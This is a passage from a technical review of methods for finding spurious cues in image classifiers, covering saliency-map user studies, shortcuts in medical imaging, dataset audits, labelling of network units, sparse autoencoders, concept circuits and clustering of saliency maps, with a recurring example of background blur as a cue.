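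The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, the most influential training images, or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The table shows the median ratings.

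| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV users who knew about possible cues rejected the spurious model, and Adebayo and colleagues say this worked only for visible cues. They conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been told what might be wrong.

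The medians are slightly more favorable to saliency maps than that conclusion suggests. SmoothGrad users rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, whether or not they had been told about cues. TCAV users showed the same one-point difference. The informed TCAV users differed by rating both models lower, which put the spurious one below the midpoint of the scale. The influential training images didn't help people tell the models apart.

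But a rating of 3 doesn't much help a hospital or company decide whether to release a model. Telling people about spurious cues also didn't lower SmoothGrad users' median rating of the faulty model. This is surprising, because the same researchers had found that SmoothGrad maps resemble the tag's mask fairly closely when the picture contains the tag. It may be because a reader still has to notice the highlight and decide that it matters, whereas TCAV gives a score for a concept that already has a name. A median on a five-point scale is also coarse and could hide smaller effects.

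### Choosing between two bus detectors

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested saliency maps on two tasks that machine learning engineers do. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and excluded one who misunderstood the directions.

In the first task, participants chose between two ResNet-18 models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correctly labelled pictures. The other was trained on pictures in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "bus or train", so it was really a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples with both models' answers, then said which model they would deploy in three situations and which was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures.

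In the second task, they saw one model's answer for a picture and predicted whether blurring a rectangle covering 36% of the picture would change that answer.

Some participants saw no maps, some saw them only with the examples, and some saw them with the test questions too. The maps came from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle", a set of rules that drew artificial maps designed to give the answer away. In the first task, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated the right answer.

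| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

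None of the differences from the first row was statistically significant after Im and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was among people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout the first task, who did 19 points worse than people without maps (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083).

The study had about six people in each row, so it could have missed a useful effect. Its margins of error of about 10 points either way roughly match what 90 independent answers would give (six people answering 15 questions each). But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers acknowledge that they could not have detected small improvements. They did not test spurious correlations, so the result applies to shortcuts only indirectly.

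On the blur task, the simplest pattern was that a "no bus or train" answer stayed the same after blurring. In their written comments, 83% of participants without maps described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. One Grad-CAM user wrote instead that the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

On the first task, six of the 13 people with Grad-CAM maps said the car detector relied on the background, the surroundings or the edges of the picture. That may have been a fair description of some maps, but it missed the main fault, which was that the model had learned to detect the wrong vehicles. People seem to have looked for an explanation in each map when they would have done better to count the model's mistakes.

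Oracle maps made people more likely to mention the false alarms on cars (42%, compared with 17% without maps), but not significantly better at choosing the right model. Im and colleagues also found that people interpreted the oracle maps in widely different ways, although simple rules had produced them.

### Why the results differ

A good part of the disagreement comes from how easy the cue is to notice. Snow fills much of a picture, has a familiar name and obviously isn't part of a wolf. A blurred background is harder to name, and it looks normal because photographers blur backgrounds on purpose. If a map highlighted a blurred hedge behind a beetle, most people would probably think the classifier was using the leaves rather than the blur.

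Knowing what to look for also helps, though it wasn't enough for the SmoothGrad users. Ribeiro and colleagues did not tell their students about the snow, but they gave them a strong hint by showing them two mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues point out that in ordinary work a developer inspects maps one picture at a time and has to form a hypothesis from them. If the pictures don't contain the cue, the developer has to notice something odd in their maps.

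The quality of the map also matters, including how it behaves on sound models. Suppose that one in five classifiers relies on a hospital tag, and that maps highlight the tag for 90% of those classifiers but also for 70% of the others. Out of 100 classifiers, the tag would be highlighted for 18 faulty ones and 56 sound ones. The chance that a classifier with a highlighted tag is faulty would then be 18 in 74, or 24%, barely more than the 20% before seeing the map. These numbers are invented, but the watermark experiments with cats and dogs suggest that the rate for sound classifiers can be high. The snow experiment couldn't measure this rate because it included no sound classifier.

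A better map would help with this last problem, but the oracle results make me doubt it would be enough. Readers also need to know what a highlight means and how it relates to their decision.

### Medical images

Mistaken judgments matter most in medicine, where patients may not find out that a model has failed. Testing a device's effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions would reveal such failures, but few devices are tested this way. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that, of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), developers had tested only 3 for these effects.

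Saliency maps have helped expose shortcuts in this field. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of patients with and without the disease came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. The classifiers did very well on new X-rays from the same sources and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

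The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on it to mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the classifier used these markers by editing the X-rays in two ways. They trained a second network to alter X-rays so that the classifier would label them positive or negative, and this network changed the markers too. They also swapped markers between X-rays and measured the effect on the classifier's output.

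They also warn that testing at another hospital may not be enough, because the same shortcut may work there. If both hospitals use a portable machine for their sickest patients, a classifier that recognises the machine could pass the test at either.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had radiologists outline the signs of disease on chest X-rays and measured how well seven saliency methods located them. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for signs that were small or had complicated shapes.

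This is a good reason not to use these maps to show a doctor where the disease is. It is weaker evidence that they misdescribe the classifier, because if a classifier relied on a letter in the corner of the image, an accurate map of it would score badly too.

### Recognising the machine

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (June 2026), Bender, Knopp and colleagues studied a cue that, like blur, is spread across the whole image. Photoacoustic imaging devices send laser pulses into the body and record the sound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The researchers examined four devices of the same model and found differences in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors, among other things.

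They then used calf scans of 295 people from two of these devices. About half had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. The researchers corrected the scans for the known differences between the devices, which removed much of the difference a person could see. A network could still tell the two devices apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, even when it was given only tissue. On patches 3 mm wide, the AUROC was 0.98 with all the light wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

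To find out whether this affected diagnosis, Bender and colleagues trained disease classifiers on selections of scans in which device and disease were correlated to different degrees. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient. When half of the scans come from each device and half show patients, phi is simply

φ = share of patients among device 1's scans − share of patients among device 2's scans

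A phi of 0.5 between device and disease would mean that 75% of one device's scans and 25% of the other's show patients. A classifier trained at this strength did well when the test scans had the same or a stronger correlation, but its AUROC fell as the correlation weakened or reversed. It tended to classify people scanned on one device as healthy and people scanned on the other as ill. Some bias appeared even at a phi of 0.25 (a split of 62.5% to 37.5%). When device and disease coincided completely, the classifier's predictions depended only on the device.

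The disease, with an AUROC of about 0.77, was much harder to detect than the device, which probably made the classifier more likely to use the shortcut. The two devices were also different versions of the same device model, so two identical ones might be harder to tell apart.

Saliency maps did better here than in many earlier experiments. Bender and colleagues used HiResCAM and averaged the maps over a balanced test set. With no correlation in the training data, the maps mostly highlighted the centre of the scan, where the researchers expected signs of disease. As the correlation grew, the highlights moved to deep, noisy tissue and to the area above the skin. When the correlation was at full strength, the highlights formed an arc that matched a known pattern of electrical noise in one device.

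However, the researchers had advantages that a hospital wouldn't have. They could compare each classifier with one trained without the shortcut, average over many scans taken in a standard position, and check the highlights against noise patterns they had already measured. A single map from one classifier would be much harder to interpret. Since ordinary tissue also carries the device's fingerprint, a highlight on tissue wouldn't prove that the classifier was using signs of the disease.

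### Checking the dataset instead

Another approach is to look for possible shortcuts before training a model. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported in August 2026 on G-AUDIT, a tool from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. In one of the article's examples, a model had learned to associate clinicians' pen marks on the skin with cancer, and gave 40% more false positives when the marks were present. In the other, a model could have learned from rulers, which appear often in pictures from a cancer clinic because staff use them to track tumour growth.

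*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, which estimates two quantities for every attribute on record, such as the patient's age or the size of the image. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high.

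In the earlier example, where 80% of the beetle photographs and 20% of the truck photographs have blurred backgrounds, blur has a utility of 0.28 bits. Knowing the label would give 1 bit.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, where the task was to separate malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
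|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from, though it has nothing to do with cancer. The researchers had resized and cropped all the pictures to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried almost no information about the label in this collection, so it is an unlikely shortcut. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours.

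Although the utilities look small, Drenkow and colleagues used an artificial attribute of similar utility to estimate that a model's AUROC could fall by about 0.2 in the worst case. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), was also tested with hundreds of trained models and reliably identified planted artefacts that were nearly invisible to people.

This makes an audit promising for cues like blur, which people overlook on a map. A developer could measure background blur in each training photograph, or read the aperture from its metadata, and include that value as an attribute in the audit. But the audit can only rank attributes that someone has thought to record. It also examines only the data, so someone still has to test whether a particular model uses the possible shortcuts it identifies.

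### Judging a map by whether it looks right

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers rely too much on intuition when they evaluate saliency maps. For example, a researcher might see that a map highlights the dog in a photo and conclude that the method works. But the researcher doesn't know what the network used to classify the photo, so a method that always highlighted dogs would pass the same test. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state in advance what a map should show if a claim about the network is true, and what result would prove the claim wrong.

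Casper (2023) makes a similar complaint in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, arguing that researchers should judge tools by whether they help with tasks an engineer cares about, such as finding a flaw deliberately planted in a network. He led the comparison of 16 attribution tools with an edge detector, which is a test of this kind, and most of the tools did poorly.

Even careful researchers find it hard to avoid judging maps by how sensible they look. Im and colleagues chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM for their study partly because these methods gave the simplest maps and highlighted vehicles. That is reasonable if the aim is to give readers the best chance of understanding a map, but it means they picked the most sensible-looking maps before they knew whether those maps were the most accurate. Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines has the same weakness if the score is used to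 measure how well a map explains the model. The outlines are more precise than one person's impression, but they still show where a good classifier should look.

The usual defence of saliency maps is that they can be useful without being proof, because they suggest hypotheses that researchers can then test by other means. The horse tag and the COVID-19 markers both support this, since in each case the researchers edited the images after looking at the maps. Leavitt and Morcos also accept using intuition to form hypotheses, but they object to stopping without testing them.

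The defence works best when a map highlights something suspicious, because a test will then expose a false alarm. It doesn't help when the map misses a cue, since a map that highlights only the beetle gives no reason to test the background. For a cue like blur, the hypothesis may have to come from elsewhere, such as checking how the photographs were taken.

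## Finding spurious cues through units and concepts inside the network

Developers can also form hypotheses about cues by examining the network's internal units, many of which respond to patterns people can recognise, such as water, fur or wires. If a unit that responds to water adds a lot to the score for "otter", a developer learns that the cue is water as well as where it is in the picture.

### Asking people to label units

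Singla and Feizi turned this idea into a procedure in *Salient ImageNet*. They worked with "neural features", the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50's last layer before the class scores. They chose an adversarially trained network because units in such networks tend to match recognisable patterns.

People can't inspect 2,048 units for every class, so the procedure starts by ranking them:

importance of a unit for a class = its average activity on images the network assigns to the class × its weight in the class score

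Suppose a water unit has an average activity of 1.5 on otter pictures and a weight of 0.4, and a whisker unit has an average activity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8. On average, the water unit adds 0.6 to the otter score and the whisker unit adds 0.4, so the water unit ranks higher. An earlier method looked for units associated with the network's mistakes, but it can miss a cue that helps the network get the right answer.

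Singla and Feizi kept the top five units for each class and showed crowd workers the five images that activated each unit most. Each image came with a heatmap, which is the unit's grid of activity enlarged to the size of the image. It also came with an amplified version, made by changing the image in 25 small steps that increase the unit's activity. In one example, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, but the amplified image shows that the unit responds to the wires.

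Five workers then judged whether the pattern was part of the main object, and the majority decided whether the unit counted as core or spurious. In a trial run, the researchers had instead defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label, but workers called a dog's limbs spurious because a dog is recognisable without them.

Finally, for each unit, the researchers collected the 65 images from the class's training set that activated it most and used the heatmaps as masks. To check that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing throughout, they asked workers to compare the five images with the highest activity and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers said that they did. Labelling a unit from five images therefore produced usable masks for many more images.

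The study covered five units for each of 232 classes, and workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs spurious. They judged all five units spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000.

### Adding noise to the cue

The labelled units belong to one adversarially trained network, and most developers use ordinary ones. To find out whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the same cues, Singla and Feizi added noise to the masked regions:

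noisy image = x + σ × (z × m)

Here x is the image, z is random noise, m is the mask, and σ, usually 0.25, sets the strength of the noise. A pixel with a mask value of 1 gets the full noise, and a pixel with a value of 0.2 gets a fifth of it.

Adding noise to the keys around a space bar lowered accuracy by 46 points. For drakes (male ducks), noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered accuracy by 42 to 46 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by less than 5. This looks like strong evidence that the network recognised drakes mainly by their surroundings.

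But the spurious masks tended to cover more of the picture, so they added more noise in total. Singla and Feizi therefore also tried stronger noise on the core regions, to make the totals about equal. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for one spurious and one core unit per class.

| Class | Noise on spurious region | Same strength on core region | Similar total noise on core region |
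|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Lycaenid butterfly | 43.1 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Ringlet butterfly | 36.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

Singla and Feizi say the trends are similar after this correction. That is true of the drake and the butterflies, but the order reverses for the coucal and the jacamar. The test still shows that the network is sensitive to these backgrounds, but not that they matter more than the bird.

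Across the whole dataset, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

### Sorting photographs by how much of the cue they contain

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, raise further objections to the noise test. Noisy pictures don't resemble the real photographs on which a classifier might fail, the results depend heavily on the noise settings, and some networks have seen noise in training, so comparing them with others is unfair. Their alternative is to sort photographs that already exist. They define the spuriosity of an image x for a class as

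spuriosity(x) = average over the class's spurious units of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / sᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the activity of unit i on image x, and μᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activity within the class. Suppose the water unit's activity averages 2 on otter pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A picture of an otter in a river, where the unit's activity is 3, then has a spuriosity of 2, and a picture of an otter on a log, where the activity is 1, has a spuriosity of −2.

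The "spurious gap" is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. The researchers measured it for 89 models on the 357 classes that had at least one spurious unit. Every model's accuracy was lower when the cues were absent, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

CLIP models that had not been trained on ImageNet labels did better on the low-ranked images than their accuracy on the high-ranked ones would predict. Training a classifier on ImageNet on top of the CLIP encoder reduced this advantage. Adversarially trained networks did worse than predicted.

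The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and the class-by-class gaps correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of models. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's training data affects these biases far more than its training method. But photographs without the usual scenery may also be harder for other reasons, such as an odd angle or a partly hidden animal, which would produce similar gaps in every model.

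The researchers also tried to close the gap, and their results help a little to separate these explanations. They retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. The gap fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. So the networks had already learned features that could identify these objects, but the last layer had given those features too little weight. Some of them could still be features that help with odd angles.

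In 15.7% of the classes, the spurious cue made models less accurate. Models were 54 points worse at recognising a car wheel when the picture strongly showed the car's body, which was the spurious cue. Car bodies are also evidence for several kinds of car, and some of these pictures show a whole car so prominently that "car wheel" is arguably the wrong label. Almost two thirds of the spurious features were core features of some other class.

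The researchers also tested which property of a region matters, something a saliency map can't show. They turned regions grey to remove colour, blurred them to remove fine texture, or rotated small patches to break up shapes. Rotating patches of the books on a bookcase changed one prediction to "tobacco shop", so the books' shape mattered. Blurring the keyboard and desk in another picture corrected a wrong answer. To test for bokeh this way, they would have to sharpen the region instead.

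### Cues spread over many units

A cue can have a large effect without strongly activating any single unit. Suppose a bird feeder adds 0.3 points to the "hummingbird" score through each of ten units. If five other units add a point each, none of the ten will rank in the top five, although together they add 3 points.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for combinations of units. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of numbers varies most. For each class, the numbers are the units' contributions to the score, meaning each unit's activity times its weight. A component v then changes the score of an image by

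contribution = (sum of the entries of v) × (v · (c − c̄))

where c lists the image's unit contributions and c̄ is their average for the class. In the feeder example, v has ten equal entries of 1/√10, which add up to √10. If the feeder raises each of the ten contributions by 0.3 above average, v · (c − c̄) is 3/√10, and the component adds the full 3 points. The supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* compares the top five components with the top five single units for classes such as koala and mountain bike.

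Neuhaus and colleagues also used a stricter test, counting a cue as harmful only if it could trigger the class without the object. For example, graffiti could trigger "freight car", and bird feeders could trigger "hummingbird". To test for such cues, they sorted photographs into those that showed the object, those that showed only the cue, and those too unlike either to use. The cue-only photographs became the Spurious ImageNet dataset, which developers can use to test any ImageNet classifier.

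These are real photographs, so noise or pasted edges can't explain the result. If a classifier labels a feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird, the bird isn't necessary for that prediction. However, an ImageNet classifier must output one of 1,000 labels even if none fits, so some of these errors may be the closest available label. The errors are more worrying when the photograph also contains an object that does have a label.

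The test also misses weaker cues. A blurred background may be enough to decide the classifier's choice between two insects in an unclear picture, but the classifier would probably not confidently label a photograph of nothing but blurred green as a beetle. Blur could therefore cause mistakes without counting as harmful by this test.

Once people have identified a harmful component, its contribution to the class score is known. The repair method, SpuFix, uses that contribution to reduce the component's influence on the score, without retraining or new labels. In the feeder example, removing the component would take away the 3 points and leave the rest of the score unchanged. SpuFix can only repair cues that people have already found, and if a component mixes the feeder with the bird's beak, the correction also removes some good evidence.

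### Letting another model describe the units

Labelling thousands of units by hand is slow. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this work with CLIP, a model that gives similar lists of numbers to pictures and text with similar meanings.

For each unit, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, about 30 for ImageNet, and crops them to the part that activates it. CLIP converts the crops into lists of numbers, and their average represents the unit. A developer can then type "watermark" and find the units whose averages are closest to that text. Because some units are close to almost any text, the search subtracts each unit's similarity to an empty prompt from its score. If two units score 0.30 and 0.28 for "watermark" but 0.25 and 0.20 for the empty prompt, the second is the better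 match, because its adjusted score is 0.08 and the first unit's is 0.05.

SemanticLens can also compare every unit with lists of valid and spurious concepts that the user supplies. For a skin cancer classifier, the valid list might include an irregular border, a sign doctors check for. Units that match neither list count as unexpected, and the developer can investigate them without having to guess the cue first. The method also measures how much each unit contributes to particular predictions.

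A developer could search for "blurred background" in this way, which makes SemanticLens more promising than a heatmap for finding bokeh cues. But CLIP's embeddings of the crops would have to capture the blur they share. If the crops all show soft green leaves, their average embedding may be closer to "leaves" than to "blur", even if blur is what activates the unit.

Even with automatic methods, someone has to decide what counts as spurious. Serre Lab's *LENS Project* lists automatically extracted concepts and their importance for every ImageNet class. For "espresso", it lists black coffee, foam and a handle, and describes the handle as a bias, though someone who thinks of an espresso as a drink in a small cup might disagree.

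### Sparse autoencoders

People can't label a unit as core or spurious if it responds to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes the activity x of one layer, rewrites it as a longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from z. Training typically minimises

error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly the second term pushes entries towards zero. The hope is that each entry of z will represent a single concept.

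Suppose a layer has only two units. Snow activates the first, white fur activates the second, and blur activates both equally. If every concept's direction has length 1, the activations (1, 1) can be reconstructed perfectly from snow and fur, with two entries of 1 that total 2, or from blur alone, with one entry of 1.41. The second term is smaller for blur alone, so the autoencoder would use that reconstruction. Blur therefore gets its own entry without having its own unit, which is why decompositions of this general kind could find the bokeh features described earlier. But a sharp picture of a white wolf in snow would also produce (1, 1), and the autoencoder would wrongly represent it as blur.

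*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these methods fail in practice. The concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in a language model's activity on chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Changing a concept's activity can work on some inputs but fail or have side effects on others.

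Their evidence comes from language models, but one of their arguments applies directly to spurious cues. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "man", and the data can't show which. If every beetle in a collection has a blurred background, a concept that is active on all of them could represent beetles or blur. Researchers would need pictures of beetles with sharp backgrounds and trucks with blurred ones to tell which.

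### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find spurious cues without asking people to inspect each one. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the calculations inside a transformer's layers using a few active concepts, which can affect several later layers. Its weights therefore show how strongly one concept feeds into another, regardless of the image.

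Two concepts can have a large weight between them and hardly ever be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply the weight by how often that happens:

connection from s to t = (share of cases in which both are active) × (weight from s to t)

They call the resulting network of connections a concept circuit. To test it, they switched off the ten concepts with the strongest connections for each of 50 ImageNet classes by replacing their activity with its average. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while switching off random concepts did not lower it. The accuracy of DINO, a self-supervised transformer, fell less, from 76% to 62%.

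One way to look for spurious cues is to take the concept that most affects a class score and examine the concepts that feed into it. The table shows the rule.

| | Often active in pictures of the class | Rarely active in pictures of the class |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong connection** | "Causal" | Spurious |
| **Weak connection** | Shared by many classes | (no name) |

The rule identified graffiti as a spurious cue for "freight car" and bird feeders as one for "hummingbird", as Neuhaus and colleagues had. Chen and colleagues report results for only these two classes, so we don't know how often the rule is right.

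The rule also has a serious flaw. If a cue accompanies nearly every picture of a class, it counts as causal because it has a strong connection and is often active. In the earlier example, 80% of the beetle photographs have a blurred background, so a blur concept would count as a legitimate sign of a beetle. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three datasets to avoid the bias of any one, but this helps only if the datasets have different biases. Photographers probably blur the backgrounds of insects in all of them.

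Chen and colleagues' experiment on removing a known cue is more convincing. The Waterbirds dataset pairs most waterbirds with water and most landbirds with land, so classifiers do badly on waterbirds in front of land. Chen and colleagues found which concepts were active for each background, then switched off every concept that was active for only one of them.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
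|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 48% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| SpLiCE (removes concepts chosen by hand) | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |
| Random concepts | 100% | 22% |

Accuracy improved greatly on waterbirds and fell only slightly on landbirds. But the table covers only birds on land, so it doesn't show how accuracy changed for either kind of bird on water. The researchers also had to know that the background was the cue before they could sort the pictures. They acknowledge that the transcoder captures a transformer's attention layers only indirectly, that people still have to interpret the concepts, and that the circuits don't fully capture cause and effect.

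### Looking for blur among the labelled units

Salient ImageNet's website shows the workers' votes and reasons, and at least one worker recognised blur as a cue. On the page for *feature 1556* and the jacamar, one of the five workers described the highlighted region as the "very blurred background" behind the bird. Three others mentioned a tree or branch, and the fifth just said background.

The same unit is also among the top five for the ringlet butterfly, where the workers mentioned greenery, a plant and the background, but not blur. A unit that responds to smooth green areas would fit both sets of descriptions, as would one that responds to vegetation whether or not it is in focus.

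Singla and Feizi's noise test can't settle the question, because noise on this unit's region disrupts leaves and smoothness at the same time. It lowered accuracy by 22 points for the jacamar and 37 for the ringlet. To fix the classifier, a developer should collect pictures of jacamars without branches if the cue is branches, but if the cue is blur, those pictures will help only if their backgrounds are also sharp.

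Other pages contain similar hints. All five workers assigned *feature 118* for "can opener" to the background, and one added that some of the images were blank, which suggests a cue such as the plain backdrop of a product photograph. For *feature 1797* and "fly", one worker saw "empty space" where most of the others saw flowers. In both cases the majority vote gave the right kind of answer, since neither a backdrop nor a flower is part of the object, but it doesn't record what the unit responds to.

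Workers' explanations also suggest that they relied mostly on location. They used the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified" only 29 times. The instructions encouraged this by telling them to use the amplified pictures when the heatmap was unclear. But a heatmap that highlights a blurred background looks clear, so a worker has no reason to check further. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may not find cues without a location, such as a person's gender. Blur has a location, but it occupies the same area as the background scenery.

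Workers also disagreed about some labels. They voted 3 to 2 that one of the jacamar's units was core, although two of them saw branches or a tree. For another class, the bulbul, they judged the same unit spurious. For "lakeside", they disagreed about whether the water and its reflections belong to a lakeshore. A few gave reasons that are hard to use, such as "Based on images 1-5" for a unit that responds to leaves behind a titi monkey.

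Looking at only five units per class misses many cues. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher, so there are probably others further down. Blur may be one of the missed cues, especially if its effect is spread over many units.

The choice of network also affects which cues are found. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets are unusually sensitive to the background. This makes them useful for finding scenery cues, but they may exaggerate how important those cues are for other networks. They may also miss faint cues. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues argue that the patterns these networks miss are mostly meaningless and should be ignored anyway. However, ordinary networks do learn shortcuts from compression and camera traces, which are also faint and meaningless to people. Strong bokeh changes the picture much more than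 these traces do, so an adversarially trained network could still detect it.

Editing the images would test what a unit like 1556 responds to more directly than asking more people. A researcher could sharpen the backgrounds of the jacamar photographs, or replace them with equally blurred backgrounds that aren't green, and measure the unit's activity each time. If the activity falls only when the background is sharp, the worker who wrote "very blurred background" was right.

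## Searching across many images and testing a suspected cue

Sharpening the backgrounds of jacamar photographs helps only a developer who already suspects that the classifier relies on blur. Developers can find possible cues by searching a whole dataset for patterns, including some that people overlook when they inspect pictures one at a time. They can then edit the pictures to test whether the classifier relies on a suspected cue.

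### Clustering saliency maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag by inspecting individual saliency maps, which is too slow for thousands of pictures. So they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for one class into groups so a developer only has to inspect a few from each.

The input is a trained classifier and many pictures of one class. SpRAy computes a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map for each picture and shrinks it to a grid of 20 × 20 cells. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. A matrix W records the links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, lists on its diagonal how many links each map has. The grouping appears in the eigenvalues of

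L = D − W

which are the numbers λ for which some non-zero list of numbers v satisfies Lv = λv. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

Suppose three of five maps highlight the horse and are all linked to each other, while the other two highlight a corner and are linked to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. If one horse map is also linked to one corner map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. SpRAy uses such jumps to identify groups, which the developer then inspects.

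Clustering the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps produced four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The photographs themselves formed a single group, so clustering them instead of the maps would not have exposed the tag.

SpRAy also revealed that padding was a cue for aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so they had padded wide and tall ones by repeating the pixels along the edges. This usually added smooth blue strips to aeroplane pictures, and one group of aeroplane maps highlighted these strips at the top and bottom.

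To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most, followed by a random plain colour, then sky blue. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise lowered it. The network was therefore using both the smoothness and the colour of the border as evidence.

This is the closest precedent for a bokeh cue, because the network responded to a lack of detail and the maps showed it. But the strips were always in the same place, so the shrunken maps looked alike. Blur around a beetle follows the insect's outline and position, which vary from picture to picture. SpRAy also can't recover a cue that the original maps miss.

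### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start from a known attribute and look for the different places where a model picks it up. Their method compares saliency maps from three models. For a dataset of birds on land and water, these are the bird classifier being tested, a reference bird classifier trained on balanced data in which the background doesn't predict the bird, and a model that predicts the background.

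For each picture, the method divides the three maps into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. It then uses linear regression to remove whatever the reference model's ranking can predict from the other two rankings. If the remainders are correlated, the tested classifier gives extra weight to the same places as the background model, which suggests a shortcut. Each cell's contribution to this correlation is

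contribution = z₁ × z₂

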